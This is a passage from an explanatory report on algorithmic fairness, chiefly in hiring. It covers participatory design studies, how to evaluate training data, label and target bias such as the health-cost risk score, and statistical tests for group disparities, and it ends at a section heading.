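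The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. The project took a year, and 15 participants completed every individual session.

The researchers began with factors that people had mentioned in earlier interviews, such as travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's neighborhood and the number of weeks since the recipient last received a donation. They left out organizations' types and addresses because these might have prompted stereotypes about the clients' race, gender or age.

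Each participant then saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. From these choices the researchers fitted a personal model, which scores a recipient as

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ,

where each x is a factor and each β is the weight that this participant seemed to give it. The method assumes that people apply their weights with some random error. It looks for the weights that best explain the choices as a whole, even if a few of them conflict.

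Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand and compared it with the fitted model. Ten chose the fitted model as the better representation of their beliefs, and five chose their own rule. The method influenced which preferences people expressed. For example, one staff member emphasized income and poverty when writing a rule but focused on travel time when comparing pairs. She kept the fitted model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

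For every donation, each participant's model ranked all the eligible recipients, and the models voted by the Borda rule. With m options, the option in place k earns m − k points from each vote. Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more say than others. On average they gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Here is an invented vote on three recipients, X, Y and Z, in which each group is unanimous:

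| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points for X | Points for Y | Points for Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 46 | X, Y, Z | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organizations | 24 | Z, Y, X | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers | 19 | Y, Z, X | 0 | 38 | 19 |
| Donors | 11 | Y, X, Z | 11 | 22 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 103 | 130 | 67 |

Y wins, although X has the most first places. The Borda rule favors options that nobody ranks very low, which softens the effect of the staff's very large share of the vote. Each of the three employees had about 15 votes, and each of the eight recipient organizations had 3.

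The program shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-scoring recipients, and the dispatcher makes the final choice. To test the algorithm, Lee and colleagues ran it on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gini index (0 is perfect equality, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
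| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Compared with busy human dispatchers, the algorithm spread the food more evenly, sent more of it to poor areas and shortened the drives. It is unclear how much of this came from participation, because the algorithm was not compared with one that engineers had designed alone. Dispatchers tended to remember organizations they had used recently, and almost any systematic rule would correct that. Choosing recipients at random spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32. Unlike the participants' models, random choice did not favor poorer areas, but an engineer might also have thought to favor them. A simulation on old records also can't show whether the organizations would have accepted the food or volunteers would have made the trips.

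The people who ate the food had no vote because the nonprofit had no contact details for them. Lee and colleagues relied instead on staff at the recipient organizations to represent their interests, but Dong and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that this works. Recruiting through the nonprofit's email list also produced a group with only one person who was not white.

Participation corrected at least one of the staff's assumptions. They had expected volunteers to care most about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave equal weight to recipients' needs. One employee wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from volunteers who complained.

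### Do people's views of fairness reduce disparities?

Other researchers ask people about fairness more directly. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), Cheng, Bullock and colleagues had people explore a model's data and predictions while an interviewer asked what they thought. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), participants described fairness in their own words and then developed measurable criteria.

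*I think this is fair* (2025) studied how 26 people without AI expertise assessed a credit rating system. They chose which attributes to protect, which metric to use for each, and how large a gap to tolerate. They tended to set strict limits, but these varied from person to person, so a lender would still have to decide whose to adopt.

In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) measured how disparities change when a model learns from such opinions. They trained a model to approve or reject loan applications and asked people to mark decisions that seemed unfair. The researchers then reversed those decisions, added them to the training data and retrained the model. In another version, they also used participants' views on how much weight each attribute deserved. In the first study, 58 people gave feedback without seeing its effects. In the second, 66 people saw accuracy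 and disparity figures change as they worked.

The table gives the impact ratios, where 1 means no disparity, for models that combined everyone's feedback.

| | Original model | Retrained on unfair decisions | Retrained on decisions and weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1: gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Study 1: marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Study 1: age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
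| Study 2: gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Study 2: marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Study 2: age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Disparities shrank slightly in the first study, but accuracy fell by up to 1.6 percentage points. In the second, the gaps by gender and age widened, even though participants could see the figures. With the suggested weights, the ratio for gender fell below the four-fifths threshold. Conflicting feedback may have contributed to these results. When Taka and colleagues trained a separate model for each participant, the average odds difference for age improved on average.

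The participants may have meant something else by fairness. In the second study, 31 of the 66 thought it meant treating people the same whether or not the law protects them, while 25 thought protected groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged. Treating individuals alike does not guarantee similar selection rates. In the first study, more people changed the weight of car ownership (39) than of gender (28). But the models hardly improved by the more popular standard either. Taka and colleagues measured the share of decisions that stayed the same when only the protected attribute changed, and it moved by 0.02 at most.

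Participants also had only 20 minutes, and the researchers recruited them on a general online platform instead of seeking out people whom lenders had turned down. The results therefore don't justify concluding that involving affected people backfires, but a team cannot assume that their feedback will narrow the particular gap it is measuring.

Taka and colleagues' before-and-after test comes closest to comparing disparities with and without involvement. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to make that comparison for a system that affected people helped design from the start. *The Right to AI* (2025) mentions such a comparison as something researchers could do. In health care, *Using Arts-Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* describes fairer outcomes as an assumption behind public involvement. Participatory work on bias more often produces design principles, recommendations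 and tools, as examples in Hashky and Ragan's review illustrate.

### When affected people object to the whole system

Designers can misjudge what people want from a system. Designers of school assignment algorithms typically assume that the ideal outcome is for every student to get their first-choice school. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021) analyzes how San Francisco's algorithm failed when its designers' assumptions didn't match families' goals and constraints.

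In Amsterdam, the disagreement was about whether to use an algorithm at all. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. More than half of such investigations found no wrongdoing, and officials hoped a model would lead to fewer innocent people being investigated. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what followed, using data and versions of the model that the city released to journalists.

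In the fall of 2021, city employees presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, the council told the city to stop. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, which made using the algorithm "disproportionate."

The city considered a system fair if it wrongly investigated the same share of every group, whether that share was 10% or 30%. The council objected to the amount of intrusion as well as to how the city distributed it.

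The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. In its first tests, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data. But in a 2023 pilot with nearly 1,600 applications, the model was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It also flagged more applications than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing which ones to flag. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consulting firm.

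The city's account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable. It reports that wrongful flags fell during the pilot and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. It also describes the council's role as crucial, because its members identified variables that could discriminate.

The council's fear of discrimination was reasonable, but discrimination continued after the project ended. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

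### Participation without power

The Participation Council could advise the city but not stop it. Critics worry that such consultation makes a decision look legitimate without changing who holds power, which Sloane and colleagues call "participation-washing." They give the example of cities that require participation workshops before approving building projects, where experts may hold the workshops and then ignore what people say. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) applies the term in hiring to participation that merely justifies a design reached by other means.

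People who run participatory projects hold power over them, even when they mean well. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) examines how they exercise that power through their choices. Sloane and colleagues see a conflict between participation and the way software companies make money, because a company profits by selling one product in many places, while useful consultation depends on the place. For example, a vendor might design a résumé screener with nurses in Boston and then sell it to warehouses in Texas, where no applicant had any say.

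The critics mostly want to improve participation rather than reduce it. Sloane and colleagues ask companies to obtain people's consent, offer to pay them for their work, redesign consultation for each new setting, and form lasting partnerships. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) explains that communities in such partnerships help decide whether to build a model at all. Sloane and colleagues doubt that this can work in a company under commercial pressure.

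Defenders of consultation could reply that it improves systems even when it transfers no power. Amsterdam, for example, dropped age as a risk factor after hearing from the council. But the critics could answer that a few concessions make it easier to defend the system against people who reject it altogether.

WeBuildAI addresses the objection more directly, since the participants' models vote on every donation. Even so, the researchers chose the final list of factors, the staff held the most votes, and a dispatcher could overrule the result. Lee and colleagues think an organization can reasonably decide alone when it has a legitimate measure of success, such as the shortest total driving time. Hiring has no such measure, but few employers would let applicants vote on the cutoff.

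Before releasing a program, employers could at least publish what they asked applicants, what the applicants answered, which answers changed the program and why they rejected the rest. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of how developers involve clinical staff, found that selective reporting frequently hid how much influence the participants had. Employers could also commit in advance to which objections would stop the project. People who see no result from repeated consultations may stop taking part, a problem that *The Right to AI* calls "participation fatigue."

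## Evaluating the data sources

Applicants can explain what good work looks like, but a team also needs records of it. Usually somebody has already collected these for another purpose. Before training a model on them, the team should find out where they came from, whether the target and the labels are reliable, who they cover, and how well a model trained on them works for each group. The team can then keep the source, add to it, correct it or reject it.

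Many people who build such systems consider this the most important stage. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. Most interviewees thought data collection was a better place to intervene than the model. About a fifth of the survey respondents were on teams that had tried to fix a fairness problem, and 73% of that group reported collecting more training data, the most common remedy. The interviewees' view is consistent with the randomized trial by Cowgill and colleagues, in which biased data caused most of the bias.

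But few of the teams had a procedure for choosing data. One data scientist told Holstein and colleagues, "If it is available to us, we ingest it." Among respondents whose teams had some control over data collection, 58% said they considered fairness at that stage. The typical team may do less, because the researchers sought out teams whose products had attracted press coverage for bias, and those teams may have been unusually motivated.

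### Who collected the data, and why

The origin of a dataset often explains its gaps. An employer that kept files to settle pay disputes, for example, may have detailed records of its staff and nothing about the people it turned down. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed that the creators of a dataset answer a standard list of questions about it, so that later users can judge whether it suits their task. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists the seven areas that a datasheet covers. For hiring records, a team might ask questions like these:

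| Area | Question about hiring records |
| --- | --- |
| Motivation | Did the employer keep them to choose staff, set pay or prepare for lawsuits? |
| Composition | Do they include rejected applicants? |
| Collection process | Did applicants know about the collection, and could they refuse? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling | Who rated the employees, and by what standard? |
| Uses | For which jobs would the records be misleading? |
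| Distribution | Who else may use them? |
| Maintenance | Who corrects mistakes? |

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help engineers notice problems. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers 171 photographs of faces and a request from a fictional jewelry chain for software to detect faces in its stores and later to recognize repeat offenders and suspicious behavior. About 71% of the photographs showed men, and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. The engineers explored the material for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also had a datasheet.

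Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem while thinking aloud, compared with 4 of the 12 without one. Four of the seven did so while reading the datasheet. Two of them worried that the people in the photographs had not agreed to this use, and the other two suspected bias in the sample. One engineer ignored the datasheet and never mentioned a problem, even when Boyd asked directly.

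This is encouraging but weak evidence. If datasheets had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear in about one such experiment in five. The gap also narrowed in the interview that followed. By the time Boyd asked directly about ethics, 8 of the 11 engineers with a datasheet and 7 of the 12 without one had raised a problem. Boyd's datasheet stated that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, but the writer of a real datasheet may not know about such a flaw. Boyd also did not test whether the engineers with datasheets would have built fairer software.

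Someone also has to fill in the datasheet. Little research had examined whether such documents meet practitioners' needs before *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, which describes interviews in which 14 practitioners at one technology company answered datasheet questions. Boufaied and colleagues found that the practitioners they interviewed cleaned and balanced their data in various ways but documented fairness requirements inconsistently. With old hiring records, the person who knew the answers may have left years ago, but a team can still interview the recruiters who entered the data. If nobody can say who assigned the labels or how, the team has a good reason to look for another source.

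### Whether the target stands for what matters

A dataset can be complete and accurate and still record the wrong thing. A well-known example comes from American health care, where many hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the hospitals use software to find the patients who need the help most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

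Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. They linked its scores to the medical and insurance records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The tool predicted each patient's total medical costs for a year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

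The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. A team that compared the predictions only with the labels would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared them with patients' health. If R is the risk score and H is a measure of illness, an unbiased score satisfies

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White],

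meaning that Black and White patients with the same score are equally sick on average. They were not. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern, so the difference did not depend on counting diagnoses.

This happened because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how sick Black patients were.

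To estimate how this affected the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the tool was meant to predict, so a real model probably could not achieve as large an increase.

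The researchers then trained three models of their own, changing only the target. They trained each on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients whom each model placed above the 97th percentile:

| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
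| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, even though none of the models used race. The selected patients also accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might prefer the model that predicts cost, so the choice of target depends on the program's purpose.

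Doctors did little to correct the original tool. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to test a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used stored records, so it does not show how many more Black patients received help. The new target may also retain some of the bias, because a patient who seldom sees a doctor has fewer recorded diagnoses.

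Ordinary checks can miss an error like this. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional evaluation would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) has developers ask, while they are still defining the model, whether the target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' needs. Developers can start comparing possible targets with a small sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) revisited the health-cost problem with 1,024 records, balanced by race and drawn from 3% of the available data, and found that labeling them with each of the three targets in the table was enough to identify the least biased one.

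The wrong target also affects which input variables look useful. The bias checklist cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and accidental injury were significant predictors. Neither is relevant to strokes, but people with either on record use a lot of health care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) discusses the choice of inputs in the health-cost case. Distance from a hospital, for instance, might help a model predict costs because people who live far away go less often, but it would also make those people look healthier than they are.

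Hiring teams face the same choice when they decide what counts as a good employee. Length of employment is easy to measure, but using it as the prediction target lowers the scores of any group whose members leave because managers treat them badly. A team can adapt Obermeyer and colleagues' method by finding a second measure of performance and comparing it across groups with the same predicted score. If women consistently do better work than men with the same score, the target probably undervalues women.

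### Whether the labels carry past prejudice

Even a sensible target can have biased labels if people assigned them. An employer may be right to predict who does the job well, but its records usually contain a manager's opinion of who does. Holstein and colleagues found that a team building essay-grading software had a similar concern. The company paid people to score the training essays using a detailed rubric, but the team suspected that irrelevant features of the writing still influenced the scores.

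An engineer on that team proposed secretly adding artificial essays to the scorers' pile. Each would match another essay in content but use the vocabulary and style of a different group, so a consistent difference in scores would indicate prejudice. An employer could do the same with recorded interview answers or work samples. The test is weaker if scorers suspect it, because they may then score more fairly than usual.

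Another check is to relabel a sample without showing the raters who each person is. Suppose a team takes 100 people from each group whom the records list as unqualified and asks new raters to judge their work anonymously. If the raters consider 5 of the people in group A qualified and 20 of those in group B, the original labels probably underrate group B. Relabeling costs money, but the team can use the sample to decide whether to relabel the rest. It should also check whether the new raters agree with one another, because if they often disagree, their labels are not a reliable test of the original ones.

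Neither test can supply labels that never existed. An employer knows how the people it hired performed, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. If past recruiters accepted only exceptional women, the records will contain unusually few women, and those women will be unusually good at the job. A model trained on these records may learn little about the ordinary, competent women the recruiters rejected. Employers could fill the gap by hiring, on a trial basis, some applicants whom the old process would have rejected, though few are likely to try it.

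### Whom the data cover

The team next compares the people in the data with the people the software will serve. A simple measure is

representation ratio = share of the data / share of the population served.

A group's share of the data divided by its share of the population is 1 when the group is represented in proportion. Choosing the population is difficult. A hospital hiring nurses should not expect its data to match the whole labor force, because most workers are not nurses. But comparing the data only with past applicants would leave out qualified people who never applied. It makes sense to compare the data with both and investigate any large difference.

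Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, made such a comparison for Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, which uses a commercial platform to find candidates for employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022 and compared the candidates with official labor force figures. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labor force, but none appeared in the records. According to Galdón-Clavell, such a mismatch means a system either failed to reach part of its intended population or excluded it. Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the problem, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate.

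A dataset can also include a group in the right proportion but have too few examples of some outcomes. The engineer on the essay project explained that a model needs examples of high-scoring African American students to score such students fairly, and these were rare in the company's data. The team could not find more without paying people to score large numbers of essays, and wanted to know which schools to collect from. A hiring team should therefore count the qualified and unqualified members of each group separately.

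Choosing the groups takes some knowledge of the task. A technical director told Holstein and colleagues that teams usually think of ethnicity and gender, but for software that evaluates writing, it may matter more whether the writer is a native speaker. Someone also has to know what is missing from the data. Customers of one team complained that its software for identifying celebrities failed on celebrities from some countries. A developer on the team said it was hard to add photographs of Taiwanese celebrities because nobody there knew what they looked like.

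Small counts make error rates unreliable. If a model correctly selects a share p of a group's n qualified members, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

In the earlier hiring example, the screen selected 117 of group B's 180 qualified applicants, a true positive rate of 0.65 with a margin of error of about 0.07. If it had selected 13 of 20, the rate would be the same but the margin would be 0.21, too wide to establish much about the group. Small numbers also limited the Barcelona audit, where non-binary candidates reached the shortlist at less than a third of men's rate. Galdón-Clavell treats that figure cautiously because there were only 285 entries.

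### When protected attributes are missing

All these counts require knowing who belongs to which group. In Barcelona's records, 24.0% of entries were missing gender and 14.5% were missing country of origin. Analyzing only the complete entries can be badly misleading if the people who leave a question blank differ from those who answer it.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, half of them women, and 120 men and 120 women leave the gender question blank. Among those who answered, the employer selects 114 of 380 men (30%) and 95 of 380 women (25%), for an impact ratio of 0.83. It also selects 60 of the 240 people who left the question blank. If all 60 are men, the true rates are 34.8% for men and 19.0% for women, and the ratio is 0.55. If all 60 are women, the rates are 22.8% and 31.0%, so men are the disadvantaged group. Neither extreme is likely, but calculating both shows how much the conclusion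 depends on the missing answers.

Some teams try to infer the attribute instead. A data scientist working on automated hiring told Holstein and colleagues that their team had built a "sex and ethnicity estimator" from applicants' names and the locations of their internet connections. It had many bugs, and the team decided not to use it. Other interviewees worried that using such a tool for auditing could introduce new biases, so the tool would need to be audited too.

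Even random errors in estimated group membership make disparities look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have selection rates of 0.50 and 0.35, and an estimator assigns 80% of each group correctly. The people assigned to the first group will have a selection rate of 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.47, and those assigned to the second will have a rate of 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.38. The impact ratio will appear to be 0.81 instead of 0.70, so the employer would wrongly pass the four-fifths rule. If the estimator's errors are related to the hiring decision, they could make the disparity look smaller or larger.

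Statistics about a neighborhood or school are easier to get, but they describe everyone there, not just the people who use the software. One interviewee pointed out that a company might know the makeup of a school without knowing that only its gifted students used the product.

The most reliable solution is to ask people directly, explain why, and let them decline. A team can store the answers separately from the data that the model uses. Researchers have also proposed encryption that would allow the answers to be used only in audits. Practitioners told Holstein and colleagues that encryption would solve only part of the problem, because policymakers and others involved would also have to believe it was secure. Legal limits on collecting sensitive data may narrow the options further.

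### When to collect more data

Once a team can count errors by group, it has to find out why one group has more of them. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into three parts:

error = noise + statistical bias + variance.

Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible model, because the available variables do not fully determine the outcome. Statistical bias is the additional error from using a type of model that cannot fit the true pattern. Variance is the error that arises because a model's predictions depend on the sample used to train it. For squared errors, these three parts add up to the total error. For wrong yes-or-no decisions, the parts must be weighted before they are added, and the weights can be negative.

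The gap between two groups splits in the same way:

gap = |difference in noise + difference in statistical bias + difference in variance|.

Each source of error needs a different remedy. More records reduce variance. A more flexible model can reduce statistical bias, for example when a straight line fits one group's data but not another's. Noise falls only if the team measures something new. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can close the gap in error between them without either more information or added statistical bias or variance. Adding error can mean deliberately making the model worse for the group it serves better.

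To predict the effect of more data, they use a learning curve, which describes how error falls as the number of records n grows:

error(n) = α × n^(−β) + δ.

The first term shrinks as n grows, at a rate that depends on α and β. The last term, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data. It consists of noise and any remaining statistical bias.

Here are two invented hiring models with β = 0.5. Both have an error rate of 0.12 for group A and 0.20 for group B, with 400 records from group B. For the first model, α = 2 and δ = 0.10 in group B. For the second, α = 0.4 and δ = 0.18.

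| Records from group B | First model: error for B | Gap with A | Second model: error for B | Gap with A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.200 | 0.080 |
| 2,500 | 0.140 | 0.020 | 0.188 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.120 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.064 |

The models look identical at first, but only the first benefits much from more data. The second may rely on variables that are less predictive for group B. Years of unbroken employment, for instance, might predict performance well for people who have never taken time off to care for children and poorly for those who have. Suppose adding the result of a short work test lowers δ for group B from 0.18 to 0.11. The error for group B then falls to 0.13 with the original 400 records, a bigger improvement than 9,600 more records would bring.

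A team can often tell the two cases apart before paying for new data by training the model on random subsets of its existing records and measuring how quickly the error changes as the subsets grow. With only 100 records from group B, the first model's error would be 0.30 and the second's 0.22. If the error is still falling quickly, collecting more records will probably help, but if it has leveled off, better variables are more likely to reduce it.

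This could help with a problem that practitioners described to Holstein and colleagues. One product manager said that deciding how much data to collect was "just hope and trial and error," and a developer on the same team said a wrong guess could set them back two weeks. But the curve gives only a rough answer. Chen and colleagues warn that δ is hard to estimate from a limited sample, and the forecast depends on new records resembling the old ones.

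Their own results include both kinds of gap. They trained a model on census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the difference between men's and women's false negative rates (the share of high earners whom the model missed) by 40%. But the trend suggested that a difference of about 0.04 would remain even with unlimited data.

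Much of the remaining problem may be in the predictions for managers. Among people in executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of the women who were high earners and 16% of the men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of the high-earning women and 46% of the men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available variables explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, and that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could help.

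A team cannot tell from a group's size how well a model will work for that group. In another test, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. The model's error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3% of the data, while White patients made up 71%. A team that simply collected more records from every small group might therefore spend money where it was not needed.

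Learning curves cannot detect biased labels, and Chen and colleagues leave such labels out of their analysis. If managers underrate women, collecting more of their ratings may lower the measured error for both men and women without improving the treatment of women. A team should therefore examine the target and the labels before it counts errors.

### Whether to keep the source

By this point, a team should know enough to choose a response:

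| Finding | Response |
| --- | --- |
| A group's error is still falling as the team adds records | Collect more from that group |
| The error has leveled off higher for one group | Look for better variables or a more suitable model |
| Anonymous raters disagree with the labels mostly for one group | Relabel, or find an outcome that does not depend on opinion |
| The target measures something other than the purpose | Change the target |
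| Part of the population is missing | Recruit those people, or do not use the software on them |
| Nobody can explain the labels or trace the records | Reject the source |

Collecting more data has drawbacks. An interviewee in Holstein and colleagues' study was uneasy about singling people out by a personal characteristic, even to make a product work better for them. Boyd notes that oversampling minorities exposes more of their members to privacy risks. An employer that wants more records from disabled applicants, for instance, should explain the purpose, obtain their consent, and stop collecting once more records no longer reduce error.

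Changing the product is sometimes easier than repairing the data. One company's image captioning software often labeled female doctors as nurses. The team traced the problem to an imbalance in the training data and solved it by replacing both words with "healthcare professional." This made the captions less informative, and the same approach would not work for software that has to choose between applicants. Reweighting the existing records is another option, but it cannot add people who are missing from them entirely.

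### Text collections and synthetic data

The same checks apply to large collections of text and images, but are much harder to carry out. Nobody can interview the writers of millions of web pages or find out why each one wrote. As a partial substitute, *TEDI* (2025) offers 143 questions that a reader can answer from a dataset's documentation. It applies them to more than 100 datasets that combine material such as text and images, and finds that many datasets common in research do not meet minimum ethical standards. It also describes a tension between a dataset's size and the care its creators can take. A study of documentation cannot establish that a model trained on the data will discriminate, but poor documentation makes it difficult for a team to check.

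Counting groups in text is also more complicated, because a person can be the author, the subject or both. A collection might contain plenty of writing by women but few descriptions of women as engineers. If the text is labeled and the team knows who it concerns, the team can still compare a model's errors across groups. Chen and colleagues did this for a model that predicted ratings from the text of book reviews. Its mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. Their analysis suggested that adding reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate the gap.

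An employer that uses a commercial language model to rank résumés usually cannot inspect the training text. It can ask the vendor for documentation and test the model on its own applicants. It can also evaluate the résumés and ratings it uses to adapt the model.

Synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records, can copy errors from the real records the generator learned from. If managers underrated women in the originals, women in the synthetic records will have low ratings too. A team can generate as many records as it likes from any group, so the data will appear balanced even if it contains these errors. Synthetic text can also contain proxies for gender, as researchers found in German résumés that language models had written.

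Generating synthetic records does not add knowledge about a group. Suppose a team has 20 real applicants over 60, of whom 8 are qualified, and uses them to generate 2,000 artificial ones. About 40% of these will be qualified, and the standard error of that figure will appear to be 0.01, but it is really about 0.11 because the data come from only 20 people. The team should therefore count the real people behind the synthetic records and keep some real cases out of the generator for testing.

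There seems to be little recent evidence on whether synthetic records make actual hiring decisions fairer. Synthetic records are more clearly useful in controlled tests, such as the Singapore experiment by Tan and colleagues, which compared résumés that differed only in cultural and gender markers.

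## Testing for disparities before release

A model trained on sound data can still treat groups unequally, so the team has to run the finished software on records held out of training and compare outcomes across groups. In hiring, these records usually come from past applicants. The deployer's own past applicants make the best test, because the model will be used on people like them.

### Planning the test

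A team that sees the results before choosing a measure can usually find one that makes the model look fair. One version of the invented hiring screen passed the four-fifths rule with an impact ratio of 0.90, even though its true positive rates differed by 0.15 between groups. Before running the model, the team should write down the groups, the measure, the threshold, and what it will do if the model fails.

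*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds that sort each result into pass, investigate or fail. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, also propose reporting results against two thresholds, a strict one for research and a relaxed one for executives and lawyers. They label both clearly, but relaxing the threshold for executives and lawyers makes it less useful, because these are the people who can stop a release.

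The groups should include combinations of attributes. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a language model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. However, combining attributes can make the groups small. Two sexes, six ethnic groups and two age bands make 24 groups, so 1,000 applicants would average about 42 per group. The team can start with the combinations it has most reason to worry about. It should list the others as too small to judge, because if it leaves them out, readers could assume that the system passed for those groups.

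### Whether a gap could be chance

The invented screen selected 300 of 600 applicants from group A and 140 of 400 from group B. Selection rates vary from one batch of applicants to the next, so even a screen that treats both groups alike will show some gap. The two-proportion z-test divides the observed gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

pooled rate = (300 + 140) / (600 + 400) = 0.44

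standard error = √(0.44 × 0.56 × (1/600 + 1/400)) = 0.032

z = (0.50 − 0.35) / 0.032 = 4.7

If the groups really had the same selection rate, z would be below −1.96 or above 1.96 about 5% of the time, the usual cutoff for calling a gap statistically significant. A z of 4.7 or more in either direction would occur about three times in a million.

Suppose the team tests only a tenth as many people, and the screen selects 30 of 60 from group A and 14 of 40 from group B. The impact ratio is still 0.70, but the standard error of the difference in selection rates rises to 0.101 and z falls to 1.5. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven.

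The smaller test does not show that the screen is free of disparity. If the true selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35, a test on 100 applicants will reach significance only about 31% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 350 applicants, with the groups in the same proportions. A team can do this calculation before it collects the test data. For very small groups, it can use Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes instead of relying on an approximation.

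In very large samples, by contrast, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. With 50,000 people in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% give a z of 3.2, although the impact ratio is 0.98. US guidance therefore defines adverse impact as an impact ratio below 0.8 combined with a significant difference. One drawback is that a company that tests fewer people is less likely to fail.

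### Correcting for many comparisons

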